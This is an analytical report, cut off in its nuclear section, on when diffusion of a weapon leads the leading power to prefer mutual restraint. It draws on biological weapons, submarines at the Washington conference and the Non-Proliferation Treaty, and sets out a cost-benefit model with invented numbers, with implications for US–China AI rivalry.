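# When diffusion makes the leading power prefer mutual restraint

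## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A state that leads in a military technology usually keeps developing it, because the lead brings safety and bargaining power and a pause would give rivals time to catch up. But since the 1960s the United States has several times chosen some form of restraint. It worked with the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, closed its own biological weapons programme, destroyed its chemical weapons and agreed to loose rules for cyber operations. One explanation for these choices is diffusion, the spread of a capability to more states, groups or people as it becomes cheaper, simpler or easier to copy. On this view, a leading power chooses restraint when it expects others to get the weapon soon and thinks it would be safer if they did not. People now make the same argument about AI. If powerful AI systems keep getting cheaper, the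 United States and China might each come to fear the spread of these systems more than falling behind.

### Why would the state that is ahead want to stop?

A leading power often has no reason to prefer mutual restraint. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a set size and let monitors watch it. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead in AI proved lasting and decisive, the state behind might welcome the agreement, but the state in front would have no incentive to join. The same reasoning applies outside AI, because a leader that expects a useful monopoly to last should want to keep it.

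In 1963, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson toured Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons, as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He saw a building about seven storeys high with fake windows, and a colonel explained that the Army made anthrax spores inside it in a 10,000-gallon reactor. The colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon, meaning one for use against a whole country rather than on a battlefield. He saw this as an advantage, but Meselson thought it was the best possible reason to stop. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson says the American interest was to "keep strategic weapons so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". The next best outcome was a price that only America's friends could also afford, and the worst was a weapon that anybody could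 have, even if the United States had the best version of it.

Meselson later made the argument to the Senate in his April 1969 testimony, *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He asked senators to imagine a world that treated chemical and biological arms as ordinary weapons. The United States "could perhaps outmatch all other countries" there and would still be much worse off, because countries that could not cause great devastation in 1969 would be able to. Guerrillas would also gain, because a light mortar shell filled with nerve gas is more useful to fighters who know where the government's troops are than to troops who seldom know where the fighters are.

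Meselson also thought that a nuclear power gained almost nothing from germ weapons as a strategic threat. They take days to work, they leave the victim's missiles intact, and nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work at all. So the argument combines two claims that are easy to confuse, that germ weapons would help others a lot and that they helped the United States little. Only the first is about diffusion.

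The leader's own research may make the weapon cheap. In The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966), Meselson acknowledges that chemical and biological weapons "are not cheap now" but expects them to become so once the pioneering stage is over. The article's writer adds that secrecy would offer only limited protection, since people who know that a cheap recipe exists are more likely to look for it.

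### Falling cost and falling complexity

"Cheaper" can refer to the money or the organizational change that adoption requires, and the two can move separately. In a 2010 book on the spread of military innovations, reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adoption depends mostly on money ("financial intensity") and "organizational capital". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes the second as roughly the capacity to change how one recruits, trains and operates.

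In Horowitz's cases, innovations that require a lot of money do not always require a lot of reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, and most navies have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but fairly little reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little but requires extensive reorganisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but despite the low cost, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both well established and successful with older methods, never did.

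Technical skill is a third ingredient, and skill and money can each be converted into the other. Horowitz expects the price of a nuclear programme to fall over time as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. In this report, "acquisition cost" means all the money, skill, time and organisation an actor must spend to obtain a working capability.

The ingredients still need to be tracked separately, because the newcomers differ depending on which ingredient becomes easier to obtain. If a weapon becomes cheaper but still needs a large, disciplined technical staff, the new owners will mostly be middle-sized states. If it also requires less skill, they may be non-state actors, meaning groups or people acting without a government's authority, such as terrorists or criminals. A leading power can threaten a state with retaliation more easily than a group with no territory,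 which is one reason *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing AI rivalry between states, recommends limiting what "rogue actors" can do in the first place.

An actor that can build a weapon may still choose not to. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson calls the decision to have biological weapons the rate-limiting step, since some of them require little money or sophistication. Low acquisition cost increases the number of actors whose intentions matter, but a government can't infer from it what those intentions are.

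### Four options for the leading power

A leading power that looks at a spreading technology can do one of four things, or some mixture of them.

- Keep developing it, as the United States was doing with anthrax at Fort Detrick in 1963.
- Choose denial, which means keeping the capability while stopping others from getting it. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, a rule that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes under its usual name, "born secret".
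- Choose joint denial, in which rivals that both have the capability cooperate to keep it from third parties. Washington and Moscow did this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.
- Choose renunciation, giving the capability up, alone or together with others. President Nixon did so alone in 1969, when he ended the American biological weapons programme.

Mutual restraint means that rivals accept limits on themselves as well as on others. It includes joint denial and joint renunciation, which require very different things of the leading power.

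The two nuclear superpowers gave up rather little under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. Everyone else promises never to acquire them and must accept inspections, which the treaty does not require of the nuclear-weapon states. In return, the nuclear-weapon states must share peaceful nuclear technology and, under Article VI, negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the arrangement collusion. According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers worked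 together both to share the burden of enforcement and to keep each from exploiting the other's restraint. The nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals, and China and Russia have each modernised and expanded theirs, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, which also credits superpower cooperation with sustaining the whole nonproliferation system.

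The biological and chemical treaties, by contrast, each impose the same ban on every member. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertake never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds inspections to its ban.

This difference matters for what diffusion can explain. A government may want other countries not to have a weapon without being willing to give up its own. To join an equal ban, it must also believe it can manage without the weapon. An unequal treaty lets the leader keep the weapon but needs the consent of the states it disadvantages. According to Coe and Vaynman, those states consent partly because they expect the great powers to keep their neighbours from getting the weapon too.

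### Some terms from arms control and from AI

Nonproliferation is policy meant to stop a capability from reaching actors that do not yet have it. Denial and joint denial are forms of it. Arms control is broader and covers agreed limits on weapons among states that may already have them. In the nuclear case, it was meant to remove or limit the items that create instability on both sides, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Arms control does not require friendship or disarmament. Daley recalls that the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described it in 1961 as an enlargement of military strategy.

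Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and it is rarely a purely technical matter. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Some inspections were necessary because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no instrument could show whether three was enough. Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Inspections also gave the inspecting side a chance to spy. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

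A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or harmful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone tells us very little. The paper argues that the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. A missile silo is fairly easy to recognise, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and its factory may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

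A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that, like missile silos, are hard to hide. But the use of a data centre, like that of a fermenter, is hard to identify from outside, because one working on a weapons problem looks much like one serving ordinary customers. The United States is the leading power in AI by a modest margin. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

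Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can run or alter. A developer cannot recall published weights, which is partly why nonproliferation in AI has so far mostly meant export controls on chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* observes. The same paper suggests that a state that has stolen some of the leader's secrets could then guard them against everyone else, which looks much like joint denial.

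### The four historical cases

The leader here means the state with the most military power overall, which in all four cases is the United States. It did not always have the most advanced capability in the weapon in question. When Meselson testified in 1969, the committee's chairman quoted an American general who thought the Soviet Union was better equipped for chemical warfare than any other nation.

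| Technology | Approximate date of the change | What the leader gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1963–1968 | The freedom to pass nuclear weapons to others or help other states make them | Its arsenal, and the freedom to improve and enlarge it |
| Biological weapons | 1969–1972 | All biological and toxin weapons and the programme that made them | Defensive research; nuclear weapons |
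| Chemical weapons | About 1990–1993 | Production, the whole stockpile, and the option of retaliating in kind | Protective equipment and defensive research; nuclear weapons |
| Cyber operations | From about 2015, and only in part | Under non-binding pledges, some peacetime targets and the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain; later, some dealings with spyware sellers | Its offensive tools, and their use for spying and in war |

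### What would support the diffusion explanation?

If a leading power changed its mind because a weapon was becoming easier for others to get, the change should come after a fall in others' acquisition costs, and the people who made the decision should give that fall as a reason. The change can also come before the fall, because a government can act on a fall it only expects. Meselson's warning in 1966 was about weapons that were not yet cheap. When a government acts early, the written record has to show that it expected costs to fall, or the explanation could fit a change at any date.

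Timing alone proves little, because several things usually change at once. Horowitz holds that the falling cost of nuclear weapons made it possible for more states to acquire them, and the superpowers came to cooperate against these new adopters. But the historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing in Maddux and Macdonald, gives more weight to the Soviet Union's gradual achievement of strategic parity with the United States. Nuti argues that once each superpower could destroy the other, both had to accept the Cold War status quo and find a way to stabilise Europe, where Moscow worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. The dates alone are not enough to decide between his account and one based on diffusion.

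Stated reasons are better evidence, but they can mislead. A president may announce a noble motive and act on a different one, so private papers from before a decision should count for more than speeches after it. The president's reasons may also differ from those of people who argued for the same decision. Meselson thought he had an unbeatable argument about cheap weapons, and in 1970 Nixon took his side on whether to give up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later told Meselson that the only section of his paper on toxins that had mattered to the president was the one about the president's authority and credibility.

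All four cases ended in at least some restraint, so they can show how diffusion might lead to restraint but not how often it does. Small armed drones have become cheap and spread to many armies and militias, yet no leading power has given them up.

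## How falling cost changes what the leading power wants

As a weapon gets cheaper, the leading power may first gain a reason for restraint and then lose it. Restraint benefits the leader only if it stops others from getting the weapon, which is hard to do when the weapon is very cheap.

### The calculation

Suppose a leading power must choose between developing a weapon further and holding back together with its main rival. Five quantities matter:

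- G is what the leader gains by developing, compared with holding back.
- h is the harm it suffers from each additional holder of the weapon.
- n_d is the number of other holders if it develops.
- n_r is the number of other holders if it and its rival hold back.
- E is the cost of enforcing restraint, including inspections, export controls, guarantees to nervous allies and sometimes threats.

If the leader develops, it ends up with G − h × n_d. If it holds back, it forgoes the gain, still suffers from the holders that remain, and pays for enforcement, which leaves it with −h × n_r − E. Holding back is better when

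h(n_d − n_r) > G + E

The left side is the harm that restraint prevents, and the right side is what restraint costs.

As an invented example, suppose G = 60, h = 5 and E = 10, in whatever unit a government might use to measure its own security. The right side is then 70, so restraint is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 14 holders. The numbers of holders below are also invented.

| Stage | Other holders if the leader develops (n_d) | Other holders under restraint (n_r) | Harm prevented | Cost of restraint | Better choice |
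|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 3 | 1 | 10 | 70 | Develop |
| Cheaper | 25 | 5 | 100 | 70 | Restrain |
| Very cheap | 60 | 50 | 50 | 70 | Develop |

A falling cost makes the leading power favour restraint only while restraint can still reduce the number of holders. While the weapon is expensive, hardly anyone else can afford it, so restraint would prevent little. When it becomes cheaper, many more countries could get it, but they still need materials or help that the leader and its rival can withhold. Once it is very cheap, there will be fifty holders whatever the two powers do.

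In the very cheap stage, developing the weapon leaves the leader with 60 − 300 = −240, compared with 60 − 15 = 45 when the weapon was expensive. The leader would much prefer that the weapon had stayed out of reach. But holding back would leave it with −260, so even a government that sincerely regrets the weapon's existence has no reason to give it up.

Keeping h and E fixed simplifies the arithmetic but is less realistic. E probably rises as a weapon gets cheaper, because there are more workshops to watch and more buyers to deter. This does not change the choice in the very cheap stage, where the comparison would be 50 against 60 even if enforcement were free.

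The assumption about h matters more. Ten friendly governments with a weapon may worry the leader less than one terrorist group. If the ten holders that restraint can still stop are the most dangerous ones, and each would do 20 units of harm instead of 5, restraint prevents 200 units of harm and is easily worthwhile. So a leader may have good reason to keep a very cheap weapon from a few particular actors even after giving up on keeping it from everyone.

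Both figures for the number of holders are also forecasts. The leading power may have good reason to act on them early, because it is easier to stop a country from starting a programme than to close a finished one.

### What moves each term

G depends on the leader's other weapons. If one of them already does the same job as well or better, a new weapon adds little. If G falls from 60 to 10, restraint is better for the leader even in the very cheap stage, by 50 to 20. So either of Meselson's two claims about germ weapons, that they would be cheap and that the United States hardly needed them, could be enough to make the leader prefer restraint.

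G also depends on the kind of restraint. The leader gives up less under joint denial than under renunciation, so, other things being equal, joint denial should become attractive first as the weapon gets cheaper. But the states left without the weapon will usually want compensation, which raises E.

The leader's own programme can add to n_d. Designs leak, trained people change jobs, and a successful test shows that the weapon can be built. Suppose that in the expensive stage the leader's research would eventually enable twenty more countries to build the weapon. Then n_d is 23 instead of 3, restraint prevents 110 units of harm, and the leader should stop even though the weapon is still expensive. If those countries would have learned to build it just as quickly without the leader's research, stopping the programme prevents no extra harm. Governments seldom know which is true.

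The main rival affects several terms. If it refuses to join and keeps developing, the leader falls behind by holding back, so G rises. The rival's programme may also teach or supply others. In the cheaper stage, just seven extra holders under restraint (12 instead of 5) reduce the harm prevented to 65, and the leader is then better off developing even before counting the lost lead. A rival that joins can share the cost of enforcement, but it will decide using its own G and h, and it may favour a weapon that hurts the leader more than itself.

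### Why the strongest state may have the most to lose

The power-projection theory defended by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig bears directly on h, at least for nuclear weapons. According to this theory, a state opposes nuclear weapons in any country where it could otherwise use its own forces. Kroenig compares it with political relationship theory, according to which states oppose nuclear weapons in the hands of enemies and worry less about friends. Both theories are meant to explain why great powers fight proliferation hard in some cases and not in others.

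The reasoning is that a state able to send an army abroad can intervene, or get its way by threatening to. Once the target has nuclear weapons, intervention risks a nuclear exchange and the threat becomes harder to believe. A state that could never have sent an army there loses much less, so the same new arsenal may take away much of the leading power's freedom of action but almost none of a small, distant country's. In the inequality, the leader has a higher h than most other states, so it should reach the point where restraint is worthwhile before they do.

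American behaviour fits this fairly well. According to Bell (2023), the United States has persuaded and coerced both allies and adversaries out of getting nuclear weapons. When that failed, it tried to keep the new arsenals small or out of sight. Its pressure on allies would be hard to explain if it cared only about whether a country was friendly.

Jeffrey Taliaferro's history of US policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, described in the Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies*, is a problem for the theory. Taliaferro finds that each administration from John F. Kennedy to George H. W. Bush ultimately aimed to contain Soviet influence in its dealings with these states. If so, Washington weighed the harm of a new nuclear state against the harm of weakening a useful partner. The first harm may still have been large, but the history suggests that nobody can predict the leading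 power's policy from h alone, because pressing an ally too hard is itself one of the costs of enforcement.

The theory also has a gap concerning non-state actors. A terrorist group has no territory that a nuclear weapon could protect from invasion, so the danger it poses to a leading power must come mainly from the chance that it would use the weapon.

### What determines the number of holders

Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", his account of money and organisational capital, helps with n_d. It also covers what states do instead of copying an innovation, and his dissertation lists countering it, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. A country that cannot afford a weapon may look for protection from one that has it, and a country that can afford the weapon but cannot reorganise to use it may look for a cheaper way to defeat it.

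So a fall in price does not directly determine the number of holders. For instance, a country that finds a good countermeasure adds nothing to n_d but still lowers G, because it makes the leader's weapon less useful.

Organisational capital is hard to measure, however. Horowitz tests the theory on suicide bombing, using a terrorist group's age as a sign of how rigid it has become. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international history and security, argue that the management research behind the theory points to size instead. A government trying to forecast n_d needs such a measure in advance, but scholars cannot agree on one even for groups whose choices are already known.

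A second difficulty is that capacity sets only an upper limit. An essay from the Foreign Policy Association calls nuclear technology relatively cheap and easy, and attributes the small number of nuclear states to self-restraint. It argues that countries feel safer holding back, largely because American power polices the international order. If this is right, n_r can stay low long after the price has fallen, provided someone keeps paying E. Bell thinks American policy is already becoming less effective because of a worsening balance of power, polarisation at home and reduced US legitimacy.

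### Britain and the submarine

The leading power here is the one with the strongest navy. Britain, as the leading power, was on both sides of the inequality during its long history with underwater weapons.

In 1804 the British government brought the American inventor Robert Fulton over from Paris, partly to keep his ideas from Napoleon. Fulton had designed a submarine and what he called a torpedo (now called a mine), a copper case of gunpowder that would float under a ship or lie anchored in its path. The prime minister, William Pitt, signed a contract that July and agreed to pay him £200 a month. According to Fulton's notes on their breakfast, Pitt saw that the invention might lead to the destruction of all fleets, but thought that in its present state it would help whoever commanded the seas, and that smaller naval powers could not yet use it. Fulton agreed, as long as nobody put submarines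 into use.

On 15 October 1805, Fulton's men blew up the brig *Dorothea* off the Kent coast with 180 pounds of powder. Fulton later described the test to Earl St Vincent, an admiral and former head of the Admiralty. According to Fulton's *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), St Vincent called Pitt the greatest fool that ever existed for encouraging a kind of warfare that the dominant naval power "did not want" and that would end its dominance if it worked. The remark is a clear statement of the leader's problem, but we have only Fulton's word for it, in a pamphlet meant to sell the weapon to the US Congress.

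Pitt and St Vincent may have agreed about what the weapon could do. Pitt wanted to sink the French invasion fleet across the Channel, so he saw a large G and few other holders for some years. St Vincent was thinking about the time when others would have the weapon too. Six days after the *Dorothea* test, Nelson's victory at Trafalgar removed much of Pitt's reason for wanting it.

Fulton then tried to sell Britain his silence. In December 1805 he asked for £60,000 and £2,400 a year for life, with the annuity to stop if he broke the bargain. Britain would have been paying for denial, and E would have had a price. The government took the dispute over his contract to arbitrators, who ruled against him in 1806, and he went home and published.

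The weapon was cheap. Fulton told the arbitrators that a mine cost about £18 on average, so the price of one large warship would buy more than 6,600. Yet the editor of a 1914 reprint of Fulton's pamphlet remarks that almost a century passed before anyone used the invention extensively. One reason may be that it was unreliable. In a test in New York harbour in 1807, the first two mines failed to fire and another missed its target before one worked. The weapon also needed a large organisation, since Fulton reckoned that commanding the Channel would take 2,000 boats and 24,000 men. Under Horowitz's theory, one would expect a cheap device that needs a trained force around it to spread slowly.

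Some of Fulton's critics feared a different sort of spread, in which a few men in a boat could plunder merchant ships. He answered that pirates would need skilled workmen, who might give them away, and a port, where neighbours would notice them. His argument relied on pirates still needing this organisation even when they could afford the weapon.

In the terms used above, h was very high for submarines by 1921. German boats had threatened Britain's sea trade, the centre of its power, and defending against them had been extremely expensive. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate to the Washington naval conference, reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that Germany had kept an average of only nine or ten submarines at work around Britain at any one time, while Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them.

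At the Washington conference, Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, proposed abolishing the submarine. He offered to scrap Britain's entire submarine fleet, at 80,000 tons the largest in the world, if the other powers would scrap theirs (Douglas, *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*). Britain could make this offer because it had a superior substitute in its battleships and battlecruisers, and would still have the largest fleet of them after the cuts agreed at the conference.

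No other power accepted. The low price that made submarines a threat to Britain also made them attractive to the other powers. France called the submarine an excellent defensive weapon for a country without many battleships. Japan's delegate said submarines were relatively inexpensive yet effective for an island nation. Italy thought five navies could not settle a question that concerned so many others. According to a press report reprinted in theleansubmariner's *1921* (2022), France and Italy saw the submarine as the weapon of the "weaker" nation, quick to build and fairly cheap.

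The American position was more mixed. Captain F. H. Schofield had drafted a plan for total abolition, arguing that it would hardly alter the relative strength of the navies and would save a lot of money on anti-submarine ships. His colleagues disagreed. Captain H. H. Bemis thought abolition impossible, since a nation fighting for its life would ignore a "scrap of paper". Captain Sinclair Cannon advised that the existence of submarines might by itself keep Britain from going to war. This is Kroenig's argument from the rival's point of view, since a weapon that restricts the leading power's freedom to use force can be useful to its rivals for that reason.

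After the proposal to abolish submarines failed, the conference tried to limit them. The American scheme had given Britain and the United States 90,000 tons of submarines each, and UK Parliament's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage* records that it was later extended to France at 31,500 tons. France insisted on 90,000. Lee then read out an article by a French naval officer who wrote that France now had the means to overthrow English naval power for good. The French delegation disowned the article, but Britain refused any limit on the number of ships it could build to hunt submarines. The powers signed a treaty restricting how submarines could attack merchant ships, but according to Douglas, France never ratified it, so it never came into force.

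Britain wanted mutual restraint, and the inequality explains why it did not simply scrap its own submarines. If every other navy kept theirs, n_r would be about the same as n_d, and Britain would be giving up a weapon without gaining anything. Lee therefore made his offer conditional.

The case is weaker evidence that a fall in price changed Britain's mind. Lee spoke of murder, piracy and the destruction of commerce, and the main change since 1914 was that everyone had seen how much damage submarines could do. St Vincent had objected to underwater weapons more than a century earlier, when almost nobody had them. A dominant navy may dislike any weapon that threatens big ships, whether or not it is getting cheaper.

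Britain tried again to abolish the submarine at a later conference. Its case, reproduced by the Comms Museum, was that if the submarine really were defensive, the British Empire could show a greater need for it than any other power, yet was ready to give it up. The Naval Submarine League counts five naval disarmament conferences between 1919 and 1935, none of which abolished the submarine.

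## Nuclear weapons: rivals keep their own and deny them to others

Britain's plan to abolish submarines would have bound every navy equally, and no other power accepted it. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union proposed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was much less equal, but most countries eventually joined it. The United States, the leading power overall, also had the stronger nuclear forces until the Soviet Union gradually caught up.

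### Sharing in the 1950s

The US government kept its atomic technology secret until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. It then declassified information about atomic energy, and exports slowly began. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, lists a Canadian research reactor for India, called CIRUS, among the first big transfers. It came without safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping meant to show that nuclear material stays in civilian use. This was partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out such inspections.

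Even then, American officials did not want more countries to have nuclear weapons. In February 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told colleagues that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. But they cared more about holding NATO together against the Soviet Union. After the crises of 1956–57 shook the alliance, Washington began to share some nuclear weapons and know-how with its European allies. According to the historian Leopoldo Nuti in Maddux and Macdonald, the sharing was partly meant to prevent an independent European nuclear force, but it made the Europeans more interested in having one. A congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that US control over some of its own weapons had become dangerously weak.

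### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. A month earlier, President Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a preemptive strike on the Chinese programme, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records. After the test, Johnson had the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, study how to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

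The committee gave Johnson its secret report in January 1965, warning that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It argued that civilian nuclear power was putting much of the knowledge, equipment and material for weapons into many countries' hands, and that China's test had strengthened the belief that the bomb was "feasible even with modest industrial resources". The committee made this argument about diffusion in private, so it is fairly good evidence of what senior advisers believed. A secret experiment already under way at an American weapons laboratory later supported their view by showing that a few young physicists could design a credible weapon from public sources.

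The committee also thought that one new nuclear state would lead to others. If India or Japan built a bomb in response to China's, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might follow, and it would be unrealistic to expect Germany to hold back. So the number of nuclear states could rise quickly even if the weapon became no easier to build. With each new arsenal, American "diplomatic and military influence would wane", which is roughly what a leading power would fear according to Kroenig's theory.

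The recommendations reversed much of the policy of the 1950s. The committee said the United States should support foreign nuclear power only under adequate safeguards and stop promoting it with special subsidies. It should also seek a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and press both friends and neutrals hard to join. The United States might promise to act if someone attacked India with nuclear weapons, and might help India with prestigious scientific projects, but India would risk losing aid if it built a bomb. The committee wanted Soviet help with all of this. It guessed that Moscow probably wanted to stop the spread too, because some of its own neighbours were potential nuclear states.

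The report's effect on policy is less clear. Johnson's national security adviser told him that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that there would be no public discussion of them for the time being, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The committee had drafted a presidential directive to carry out its proposals, but the White House never formally issued it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, so American policy moved the way the committee wanted, but that doesn't show that its reasoning persuaded the president.

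### Why the superpowers had to collude

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that scholars' two usual accounts of the treaty are incomplete. One describes a cartel, in which the superpowers forced all other states to go without nuclear weapons. The other describes a grand bargain, in which those states gave up the option in return for civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman build a game-theoretic model, a mathematical model in which each government chooses what is best for it given what the others will do.

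In this account, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one where they and all their neighbours have the bomb. They comply willingly if the terms are good enough. The terms included civilian technology, and many states could also count on a superpower's protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that a state could do without its own weapons if it was certain that "its" superpower would protect it from the other one. Article X of the treaty also lets a member leave if it feels threatened (Nuclear Policy 101 lecture notes, 2021).

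A few states want nuclear weapons even on those terms, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Threats, sanctions and the loss of an ally's goodwill all burden the superpowers, so they can sustain enforcement only if there are few such states.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose preventing all further spread is worth 100 to each superpower, and stopping one determined state means giving up 10.

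| Determined states | Total cost of stopping them | One superpower paying alone | Two superpowers paying half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 15 | 150 | Too expensive | Worthwhile (75 each) |
| 25 | 250 | Too expensive | Too expensive (125 each) |

The number of states determined to get the bomb also depends on enforcement. A government that is happy to go without the bomb while its neighbour does may change its mind if the neighbour gets one. So if the superpowers fail to stop one state, they may soon have several more to stop, as the Gilpatric Committee feared. Coercing a few states keeps the rest willing to abstain, so the superpowers have only a few to coerce.

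Besides sharing the burden, each superpower has to stop the other from exploiting its restraint. If Washington threatened to abandon an ally over a weapons programme, Moscow could win that country over by offering it protection. Or one superpower might restrain its allies while the other armed its own. Coe and Vaynman prefer "collusion" to "cooperation" because the superpowers' understanding was private, sometimes disguised, and came at the expense of certain other states.

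If nuclear weapons get cheaper and more states try to build them, the two superpowers have a stronger reason to share the burden of stopping those states. Past some point, stopping them all is too great a burden even for the two together.

Coe and Vaynman use archival records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They find that both superpowers pressed other states to accept the treaty, responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, and avoided helping or reassuring states that wanted the bomb. They conclude that the arrangement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. Nuti disagrees with them about a good deal but accepts that the evidence of collusion is abundant.

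### Was it diffusion that changed their minds?

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for the treaty in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting some of its own clients have nuclear weapons. Then France and China got the bomb and became much more difficult allies, so the superpowers raised their estimate of h, the harm from each new holder in the earlier inequality. This explanation for the timing has little to do with falling costs, because the estimate could have risen even if the weapon had become no easier to build.

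Nuti finds this unconvincing. He argues that Moscow's main concern "was Germany all along, not China". He cites the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the UN had said the treaty was directed against West Germany. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could bring a third world war. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

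In Washington's case, Nuti puts more weight on strategic parity. While the Soviet Union could do little damage to the United States, Washington could fairly safely put American missiles in allied countries and even give those countries some control over them. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, an ally able to launch missiles on its own might start a war that destroyed the United States, so preventing war became more important than strengthening the alliance.

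This is a good objection to treating diffusion as the only cause, but Nuti still attributes American policy partly to "the rapid spreading of technology", especially to countries such as China and India, along with the need to stabilise the arms race with Moscow. The Gilpatric report supports this account. It discusses easier access to materials and knowledge at length, but also raises concerns about the balance between the superpowers and about how to keep Germany from wanting a bomb.

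The treaty suited both the United States and the Soviet Union, though perhaps for different reasons. American officials were thinking about a long list of countries, while the Soviets seem to have cared most about one.

### Controls on suppliers after India's test

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in the CIRUS reactor, using heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), he and President Nixon had earlier been dismissive of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

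The test drew attention to gaps in the treaty. The treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and equipment, but did not cover technology itself. An existing committee of exporters had agreed on which items needed safeguards, but had left out the technology for making weapons material. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

Kissinger's staff warned him that more nuclear states would feel more independent, "diminishing American influence", and that even "subnational groups" might one day threaten the United States. Kissinger was less alarmed. He told them that no new nuclear country would threaten America before it threatened fifty others, and that he did not want to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when those others had more at stake. He agreed to act, but wanted other governments to share the responsibility. His reluctance fits Coe and Vaynman's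 point about cost.

Kissinger decided to approach Moscow and Paris first. By December 1974 the Soviets had agreed to attend a suppliers' meeting, only seven months after declining to criticise India's test. The French were harder to persuade because they feared looking like part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. They joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to come without France, so France, the most reluctant of the important suppliers, could set the terms for everyone.

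In late 1975 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, also called the London Club, agreed on export guidelines. Members would require safeguards on listed exports, ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives, and show "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology. The guidelines were voluntary and applied only to sales to states without nuclear weapons. France would not accept a requirement that buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, so the guidelines did not include one. They also left out most dual-use equipment. The United States went further on its own with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, under which it renegotiated its nuclear export agreements, according to ADST's oral history *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test May 1974* (2015).

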